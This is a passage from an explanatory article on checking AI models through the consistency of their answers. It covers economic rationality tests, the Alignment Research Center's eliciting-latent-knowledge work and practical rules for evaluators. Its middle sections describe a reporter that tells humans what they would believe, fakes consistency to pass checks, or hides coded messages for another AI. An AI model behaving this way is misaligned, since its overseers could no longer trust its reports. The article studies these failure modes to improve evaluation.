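The second theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers investments that pay different amounts depending on what happens. It gives the exact conditions under which a single set of probabilities and a single attitude to money could explain all of an investor's choices. A model might state consistent probabilities but ignore them when it invests, and checking its choices against these conditions could detect that. Andrews found no published study that had applied this test to language models.

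All three tests need only the model's own answers to invented problems, so they would work on a model whose answers no human can grade. But Andrews stresses that the beliefs and aims behind consistent choices "could be arbitrary", so a model that reliably invested in whatever did the most damage would pass. Andrews cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, averaged more than 0.997 on the index for purchases, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. The experiment involved only two goods and few sets of prices, but it shows that a near-perfect score doesn't require great ability.

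Failing a test of choices also proves less than failing a chess check. Two equivalent chess positions have the same true value, but nothing requires a careful investor to satisfy Echenique and Saito's conditions. Some people avoid bets whose odds they don't know, and Andrews notes that this caution may be desirable in an AI system facing real uncertainty. It could also make the system fail the test. Evaluators would have to decide which kind of rationality they want before testing for it, and a weaker standard would let more behaviour pass.

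### Models that report what humans would believe

A model could also be consistent because it always tells people what they would conclude themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and humans choose the plan whose video looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the tampering.

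The developers therefore train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that humans understand, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator puts the system's internal information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when a person would be fooled, which is when the developers need a truthful answer.

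Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistencies between the reporter's answers about different situations. For example, two burglaries might be almost identical, except that a person could spot the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a human.

Their more detailed example uses probabilities. Suppose that some harmless-looking action, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, is really a step towards hacking the camera. The system predicts a 49% chance of tampering after this action and an unrelated 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A direct translator would report both figures and treat the events as unrelated.

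A human simulator answers like a person who doesn't know what the action does. To that person, tampering and a successful defence are equally good explanations of a video in which the diamond looks safe, so the simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. An evaluator could notice this mismatch and penalise it without knowing what happened to the diamond.

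The counterexample is a reporter that learns to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". It starts from what a human would believe, predicts which patterns would look suspicious, and changes enough answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. The strategy might also take less computation than answering honestly, because faking consistency mostly requires a model of the human, while direct translation requires working through the system's own knowledge, which could be vastly larger. In that case, training that favours less computation would favour a reporter that fakes consistency over an honest one.

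They describe this argument as "very far from watertight", and leave open that some consistency check might make honesty the cheaper option.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses the popular idea of rewarding a reporter if its answers help a second AI, for example to reconstruct what is going on inside the AI that the reporter describes. A human simulator's answers should be less useful for this because they leave out what people don't know. But where humans are unsure of the truth, a dishonest reporter could make up answers that pass information to the second AI in code.

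Several entrants proposed consistency rules to prevent this, since a reporter whose answers must agree with each other can't choose each one freely. The centre replied that the reporter could still choose between whole sets of answers, each consistent and compatible with the video. Even the answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera could be part of the code, because the video doesn't settle that question. The centre still awarded prizes for such proposals, because its reply also assumes that the reporter can encode information this way efficiently.

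This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that existing models contain a complete human simulator. The closest experiments are much simpler. In them, probes trained without correct answers sometimes picked up a character's opinion from the prompt instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues also list human beliefs among the features that such methods might mistake for truth. But an evaluator who relies on consistency alone can't rule out a human simulator, and this becomes more of a concern as models come to know more than the people checking them.

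### Rules for evaluators

Evaluators can limit these problems, although each precaution has drawbacks. The cheapest is to store every answer as the model first gave it. One of FutureSearch's agents takes several minutes and about a dollar to produce a forecast, but storing the forecast costs almost nothing, and asking again later may give a different answer. The record should include refusals and failed attempts, because leaving them out would have made Hu and colleagues' models look far more consistent than they were. The main drawback is that the evaluator has to protect any private information in old answers.

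Measuring discrepancies before removing them also takes little effort, but a published figure can mislead. An average hides rare, large discrepancies, so evaluators should also report the number of sets they tested, the share that failed and the worst case. Publishing the figure also gives developers a reason to reduce it, whether or not the answers improve. Someone who has to act on a forecast still needs one number, so the evaluator can publish the reconciled forecast alongside the discrepancy.

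Holding some checks back is hard because once someone has adjusted a set of probabilities to be fully consistent, they will pass every check on those same questions, including checks that nobody used. The evaluator needs new questions, which the model must answer separately. Repair requires only the extra queries, because the evaluator can test the original answers first and then use every known relation to adjust them. In training, however, developers can't use the relations they hold back to improve the model.

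Fluri and colleagues' results suggest that held-back checks can reveal when a gain in consistency is limited to the check it targeted. They told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on opposites fell from 19 to 5 of 175, but failures on paraphrases rose from 13 to 18 of 104, and failures on Bayes' rule rose from 30 to 35 of 51. The two increases are small enough to be chance, but the improvement didn't spread to the other checks. An evaluator who had tested only opposites would have thought the model much more consistent. An evaluator would need several hundred questions for each check to tell whether increases of this size are real.

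Using many kinds of relation makes it harder for a model to pass by learning one trick, but someone has to verify that each relation holds. Even simple relations have exceptions. In 223 of Hu and colleagues' 500 rotated pairs, the original position still allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were only approximately equivalent. The researchers had to use Stockfish to confirm that the difference was small. If a model outperformed every available referee, evaluators would have to use only relations they can prove, which may be few. They should also combine random tests, which estimate how often a model fails, with deliberate searches, which find the worst failures but exaggerate how common they are.

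None of these precautions reveals an error that all the answers share. To find one, evaluators have to compare some answers with outcomes, experiments or computer-checked proofs. But the outcomes of long-term forecasts arrive too late to be useful, experiments can be expensive or dangerous, and a computer can check a proof but not whether the formal statement means what people intended.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. A human simulator and an honest reporter give the same answer whenever people are right. If experts are wrong about 2% of questions, the two reporters will differ on only about two questions in a random sample of 100. Evaluators should therefore look for cases in which experts confidently expected one result and then observed another. Such cases are rare, and each is useful only until it enters the next model's training data.

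Where correct answers are known, evaluators can also measure how many errors the consistency checks miss. In chess, precomputed tables give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. An evaluator could run an engine on such positions without letting it consult the tables, count its errors, and see what share of them the consistency checks caught. That share might differ in positions with more pieces, but it would give the evaluator some idea of how far to trust a result with no inconsistencies.
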